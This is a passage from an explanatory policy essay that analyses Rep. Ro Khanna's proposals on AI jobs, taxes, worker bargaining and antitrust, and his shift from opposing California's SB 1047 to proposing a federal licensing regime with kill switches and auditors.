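Khanna's plans for talent are older. His 2022 book, *Dignity in a Digital Age*, argues for taking technology jobs to people who don't want to move to California. He told Angwin that the first step was a large investment in land-grant universities (public universities founded with gifts of federal land), historically Black colleges and smaller private colleges. These schools would work with companies to teach digital job skills, as he was already doing with Google in some rural communities. The second step was to require technology companies bidding for federal contracts to have a certain percentage of rural, Black or Latino workers, and he wanted something similar for gender.

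The racial quotas would probably fail in court, because the Supreme Court has applied its strictest test to racial preferences in federal contracting since 1995. A rural quota would be much safer. Either way, the plan would spread wages rather than power, since Google would still direct the work of a programmer it employs in Ohio.

Khanna himself has given a strong reason to doubt that the industry will spread out. When Gillespie suggested that California's taxes were driving people to Texas and Florida, Khanna replied that Austin and Miami had nothing like the ecosystem around Stanford and Berkeley, and that the AI boom had widened the gap. If he is right, training programmes might bring jobs to other regions, but the companies that decide what to build would stay where they are.

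His later plan addresses a different worry, that AI will take the jobs young people trained for. In September 2025 he told Axios that a new government agency, a Future Workforce Administration, should hire young people for a few years so that their skills don't atrophy. By the Stanford speech the plan had grown into a public jobs programme covering science, clean energy, childcare, eldercare and help for small businesses, alongside 1,000 new trade schools and technology institutes. In May he spoke of putting a million people to work.

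### Hiring the founders and leaving the company

Large companies have also gathered talent by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff, which a ban on mergers can miss. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google didn't buy any of the company, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left. Microsoft made a similar deal with the start-up Inflection in 2024.

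The main US merger law covers purchases of shares or assets. It doesn't cover hiring people, and it usually doesn't cover a licence that leaves the start-up free to license its technology to others. The start-up still exists legally, and its investors get their money through the licence fee, but it has lost the people who might have made it a serious competitor.

In 2022, before these deals, Khanna proposed banning companies from acquiring competitors. The ban as he described it then would apply only to mergers, but it could be extended. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because the staff and their know-how amounted to a business, though it then cleared the deal. A US law could likewise treat it as an acquisition when a dominant company hires most of a start-up's key people and pays to license its technology. The law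 would have to leave ordinary hiring alone, since workers' freedom to switch employers helped make Silicon Valley competitive.

### Dividends and taxes

Khanna also wants to share the money through a data dividend, an annual cheque to every American for the data they generate for companies and government. He gives no amount in the speech. A cheque of $100 for each of about 340 million people would cost $34 billion a year, slightly less than Anthropic's current annualized spending on compute. Pricing the data fairly would be nearly impossible, because all the data together is worth a great deal, but one person's share is worth almost nothing to a company that has everyone else's. In practice the dividend would be an equal grant paid for by a tax, and it would not give people control over how companies use their data. The Internet Bill of Rights in his 2022 book would give them more, because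 it requires consent and limits what companies may collect.

The token tax would fall on businesses that use AI to displace workers. A token is a small piece of text, and AI companies charge by the token. Khanna argues that the tax code favours machines, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that companies pay about 30 percent in tax when they hire people and almost nothing on digital tools. He has a point, but the tax would be hard to design. A tax of 10 percent of the price would raise $1.30 on an AI task that costs $13 this year, but only 10 cents on the same task next year if prices fell 13-fold. A fixed sum per token would avoid that, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers gets no bill for tokens, so the government would have trouble measuring its use. The government would also have to decide which uses displace workers and which help them.

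Of these proposals, only the wealth tax has a specific rate. He supports a California initiative, which was aimed at the autumn 2026 ballot, for a one-time 5 percent wealth tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. He told Gillespie that the money should pay for health care and child care, but that the tax should exempt founders' voting shares and illiquid assets, such as a start-up stake worth a billion dollars only on paper.

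Critics of the initiative read one of its clauses as valuing a founder's stake by its share of the votes. Suppose a founder owns 3 percent of a $1 trillion company but has 30 percent of the votes. The stake is worth $30 billion, so a 5 percent tax on it would be $1.5 billion. Valued by votes, the stake would count as $300 billion and the tax would be $15 billion, half of what the stake is actually worth. Khanna is right to object to that. But if he means to exempt voting shares altogether, the tax would not reach the shares that give founders control of their companies.

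Even without exemptions, the tax would do little to reduce billionaires' power. A founder with $100 billion would have $95 billion left, and would be back to $100 billion in under seven months if the shares grew by 10 percent a year. Khanna complained to Gillespie about billionaires who put $300 million into political committees, and this founder could still give that amount many times over. A one-time tax is also a poor way to pay for a permanent programme. Five percent of the $3.4 trillion that Khanna attributes to the 19 richest billionaires is $170 billion. If each of the million workers in his jobs programme cost $60,000 a year, the money would run out in less than three years.

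The main objection to the tax is that the rich will leave. Gillespie said that Mark Zuckerberg, Steven Spielberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left California over the threat of it. He also said that 11 of the 14 European countries that tried wealth taxes had repealed them. Khanna replied that the billionaires were wrong to leave, because ordinary people can't just move when they dislike a law. He said that a federal tax would be much harder to escape, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and that Silicon Valley's companies would stay because nowhere else compares.

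The federal point is strong and also helps answer the European example, which he didn't address directly. His point about Silicon Valley doesn't answer the objection, because Google can stay in California while its founders move to Florida, and the tax depends on where the founders live. If one person with $200 billion leaves in time, the state loses $10 billion from this tax, plus whatever income tax that person would have paid. He also said that Texas had no trillion-dollar companies, but Tesla, which has its headquarters there, has at times been worth more than $1 trillion.

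### A say for workers

Worker bargaining would change who controls AI, at least in the workplace. Khanna wants every large company to bargain with its workers, through a union or elected representatives, over new roles for displaced staff and a share of the gains. That share could come as higher pay, profit sharing or shorter work weeks. He told the Bucks County Beacon that workers should also have a say in how the company uses AI. His model is a set of agreements between cities and transport unions. Under these agreements, cities could add self-driving vehicles but not replace the existing fleet, and union members would get jobs in dispatch and maintenance.

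In an earlier interview, FedScoop's *Rep. Ro Khanna wants AI wealth to be redistributed*, he went further and suggested that the law could require worker representatives on company boards. He particularly wanted better representation for workers at AI companies. This is the only proposal here that would change how AI developers are governed, but its effect would depend on the number of seats. German law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. With only one or two seats, workers would gain information but little power. Workers at an AI company may also want the same things as its owners, especially if they hold shares.

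Gillespie objected that container shipping, which made trade far cheaper, would never have happened if dockworkers had been able to direct its development. Khanna answered that he would find the dockworkers new jobs and let the containers come, and that America suffers more from a lack of social cohesion than from a lack of efficiency. That is a fair defence of bargaining where both sides can trade, but it is harder to square with his position in the Stanford speech that human drivers must remain in self-driving trucks even as the technology becomes safer and more efficient. Trucking companies would then save little or nothing on wages, leaving few gains to bargain over.

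He stops well short of calling for public ownership of AI. When the Bucks County Beacon asked about putting AI under a board of federal departments and civil society groups, he said the idea made him nervous because Donald Trump might end up controlling all of it. He preferred competition and private enterprise, with strict rules.

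## Does he think AI rules can protect the largest companies?

Strict rules can weaken the competition that Khanna says he prefers. In August 2024 he opposed a California AI safety bill partly because he thought it would punish small businesses. Two years later he announced a much stricter federal bill.

Economists and politicians have long worried about incumbent entrenchment, in which a rule protects large established firms because they can bear its costs and smaller rivals cannot. The simplest cause is a fixed cost, which is the same for companies of any size. Suppose testing a model for dangerous abilities, writing the required documents and hiring an auditor cost $2 million in total. That is 0.2 percent of a $1 billion training budget but 20 percent of a $10 million one.

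Limits on open-weight release hurt small companies less visibly. Few start-ups can afford to train a large model, so many build on one that a bigger company has released for free. If a rule makes the bigger company responsible for whatever others do with its model, it may stop releasing models. The start-ups would then have to pay for access to a closed model, perhaps from a competitor.

Large companies can also gain influence over the regulator. They can afford lobbyists, and a regulator of a highly technical industry depends on its large companies for information and often for staff. A company that helps write a safety standard will tend to suggest one it already meets. Exempting small companies doesn't solve this and may make it worse, because the regulator then hears mostly from a few large ones.

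### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a model would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to publish a safety plan, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state and be able to shut the model down. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer itself controlled, and the bill did not require a government license to train or release a model.

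Khanna came out against the bill on 13 August 2024, in a statement that Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted. He agreed that AI needed legislation and said he appreciated the bill's intention, but he thought that as written it would be "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" and bad for innovation in California. He wanted legislators to start with labels on AI-generated products, then strengthen privacy law and add "serious antitrust provisions".

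His reason for the antitrust provisions was that people should not depend on "just one or two platforms for information". That concern is about search engines and social media, and has little to do with who can afford to train a model. He did not say that the bill would help large AI companies, though it would if it did punish their smaller rivals.

### The letter he signed

Two days later Khanna and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting harms such as deepfakes. They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to fully control what users do with open-source software.

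The best-known warning about entrenchment is in a different letter. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, told the speaker of the California Assembly that the bill risked "cementing into place the existing dominance" of large AI companies. They added that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulators to protect their own power. Khanna did not sign this letter, so its warning should not be attributed to him.

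Lofgren and Eshoo recall that the letter he did sign warned of incentives for developers to move to closed development, which would leave small companies with fewer free models to build on. But the letter seems not to have mentioned the dominance of large companies. Roll Call and Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* both quote it, and neither reports anything in it on that subject.

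Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered Khanna and the other signatories by name. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote for the group that the bill would cover only the most advanced models, which billion- and trillion-dollar companies were developing. A company couldn't avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone doing business there. Gandhi also denied that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist yet. The bill didn't make the guidance compulsory, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published some that July.

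### A start-up with $10 million

A start-up that spent $10 million training a model from scratch in 2024 would have no duties under the bill. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $10 million pays for 5 million hours. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the bill's computing threshold. The start-up would also be $90 million below the cost threshold.

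Cheaper chips wouldn't change this. A model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered, so a company that reached 10^26 operations for $50 million a few years later would still be exempt.

The start-up might instead spend its $10 million on fine-tuning, or training someone else's model further for a particular use. Government Technology reports that Wiener had amended the bill to deal with this case after start-up investors complained. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not be liable, and above that sum the responsibility could pass to the fine-tuner. The amended text also set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $40 million at the prices above, so the start-up would again be exempt.

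But the developer of the original model remains responsible for it. Lofgren had made this argument on her own a week before the joint letter, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that small companies have advanced models because bigger companies make them available, and that the "natural response" to liability would be to stop sharing them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable for harm caused by somebody else's modified version.

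This is the best version of the small-business objection, but it applied mostly to future models. Meta's largest open-weight model in August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold, so Meta could have kept offering it without any new duties. The next generation might well have exceeded the threshold, and Meta would then have had to decide whether a free release was worth the legal risk. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee against misuse, but a cautious company might still have kept its model closed.

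Khanna's claim was therefore wrong about the direct costs, unless he meant start-ups rich enough to spend $100 million on one model. A few were, and $2 million for compliance would have been 2 percent of such a budget. He had a better case on the indirect costs, but his statement didn't make that case.

The large companies' response to the bill is also evidence that it would not have protected them. Google opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, told Wiener that nearly every major AI developer and investor had concerns. Companies don't usually oppose a rule that would remove their competitors, though they might if they expected to lose more from the rule than from the competition.

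Some evidence supports the worry about influence. Anthropic, one of the few companies the bill would have covered, suggested amendments, and Wiener accepted several. One abolished the planned agency for large AI models and gave its work to an existing part of the state government. Others limited when the attorney general could sue and removed the threat of perjury charges, a threat opponents had exaggerated, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. But start-up investors had obtained the fine-tuning exemption in much the same way, so Wiener didn't listen only to large developers.

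Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for a reason nearly opposite to Khanna's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Removing the size threshold would have met Newsom's objection and put a much heavier burden on small companies.

### State laws and preemption

In December 2025, three months after complaining about the lack of AI regulation, Khanna opposed preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. That month, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his administration wanted Congress to override them. Another California Democrat, Matsui (2025), had already objected to plans to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI.

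It is consistent to oppose both one state's bill and a ban on all such bills. But the small-business argument is also among the best arguments for preemption. If complying with one state's law costs a start-up $200,000, complying with twenty different ones could cost $4 million, an expense that large companies could easily absorb. A single federal rule would cost the start-up less, but critics feared that the administration would override the state laws without putting a federal rule in their place.

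In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that states should defer to Congress on the matters in SB 1047. In his statement that August, Khanna objected to what the bill would do, but he did not argue that states should defer to Congress or say whether a state should regulate frontier AI.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna made his own plan for a federal rule public on 28 September 2026, when he gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act. Besides banning self-improving AI, the act would set up a federal agency to license the training and deployment of models, according to Stan. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would also regulate the advanced chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.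 An employee who disabled a safeguard or a kill switch could face criminal charges.

At the end of September Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill, and it is unclear whether he has since. In a long speech on AI rules at a hearing in early December, he called for mandatory auditing and kill switches as part of a treaty with China. Prokerala's account of the speech, *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, doesn't mention the bill.

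The agency's focus on four developers partly answers his 2024 objection. None of the four is a small business, and an agency occupied with companies like OpenAI would presumably leave the start-up with $10 million alone. A revenue threshold would guarantee this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican proposed in July 2026, applies only to companies generating at least $500 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026). The published summary of Khanna's act includes no revenue threshold.

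The harder case is a company that wants to become the fifth frontier developer. SB 1047 would have let it start training without permission, but under Khanna's act it would apparently need a licence first. If it has raised $300 million, spends $5 million a month on staff and waits six months for the licence, it will have spent a tenth of its money before training begins. The four established developers would have to wait for licences too, but they could keep selling their current models in the meantime.

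Khanna has cited nuclear power and aviation as models for a federal agency, and both give reason for concern. NuScale, a start-up that designs small nuclear reactors, said it spent over $500 million developing the information for its application to the nuclear regulator. It would have needed some of that engineering anyway, but few start-ups could afford even a fraction of the cost. In aviation, the regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Auditors who report to the agency rather than the company are a sensible precaution against this. They would still work every day among the people they were checking, so the agency would probably have to rotate them, as the nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors.

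Insurance could be an even bigger obstacle for a newcomer. Insurers have almost no data on catastrophes caused by AI, so they would charge a lot or refuse to offer cover. A very large company can afford a premium that would ruin a small one. There is still a good argument for requiring insurance. If a company with $50 million in assets causes $10 billion in damage, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss. Without compulsory insurance, a small company can therefore take risks at other people's expense that a large one would have to pay for. Requiring cover removes that unfair advantage, though it also makes it harder for small companies to enter the market.

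The act could also bring back the problem with open-weight models. The 2024 letter that Khanna signed said that developers couldn't be expected to control everything users did, but a kill switch would require control that developers don't have over copies downloaded to other people's computers. An insurer would also have to price the risk from anyone who modified the model. If the act applies these rules to open-weight models, few companies would be able to release one legally. In December, Khanna criticised freely downloadable Chinese models for having far fewer constraints against cyberattacks, and said that every AI model should "play by the same rules". Taken literally, that would rule out lighter treatment for small developers or open-weight models.

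He most likely changed his position because he now thinks the danger is much greater. In 2024 he signed a letter that dismissed existential risks as hypothetical, and by September 2026 he was warning of extinction. AI systems had also become far more capable over those two years. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can reasonably accept a less competitive industry in order to make it safer.

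He had also been listening to different people. Gandhi accused the 2024 signatories of echoing the industry's talking points. Khanna based the 2026 bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose chief executive testified at his December hearing. Politics may also have played a part, since he had fallen out with much of Silicon Valley and was a potential presidential candidate. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each explanation mattered.

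### Permission to slow down together

While Khanna was preparing legislation to slow AI development, some developers were discussing slowing down voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent advocate of slowing down, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, according to the Associated Press.

Developers have reason to want legal protection. An agreement among competitors to delay better products closely resembles an agreement to limit output, which the Sherman Act usually prohibits. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

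The case for an exemption is that a developer who slows down alone loses customers to those who don't, so each has a reason not to go first, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Congress has granted limited protection of this kind before, including in a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats.

The case against an exemption is that companies can profit from a slowdown. If every leading developer postpones its next model by six months, each saves money on training and keeps selling its old model without worrying that a competitor will release a better one. They could also use their meetings to discuss prices or agree on standards that newcomers would struggle to meet. An exemption would need to cover only specific safety measures, expire after a fixed time and require government officials to attend the meetings.

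A voluntary pause might not entrench the leading companies for long, because open-weight developers are only months behind and could use the time to catch up. The leaders would then have a strong reason to ask the government to make everyone else pause too. A pause imposed by law needs no antitrust exemption, because obeying a law is not collusion. Khanna's ban on self-improving AI would work this way.

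On 29 September, the day after Khanna's announcement, Trump and leaders of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". None of the steps the article describes limits the pace of development.

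The accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If that happened, the signatories would have helped write the rules for their future competitors, most of whom would find it harder to pay for an outside auditor and a special board committee. Congress could exempt those competitors, as California's legislature tried to do in 2024.

Khanna responded that people can't trust tech billionaires to keep them safe or protect their jobs, according to Bolt (2026), in *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires*, for the conservative site Townhall. Bolt replied that the accord doesn't require anyone to trust them. Trump had told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also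 share an interest in lenient standards, and a voluntary accord has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Khanna said in December that AI companies "will not regulate themselves".

People who share Khanna's distrust of the companies could still disagree about an antitrust exemption. Some could oppose any exemption because it would let the companies make agreements that are now illegal, while others could support one that required a public record of every meeting.
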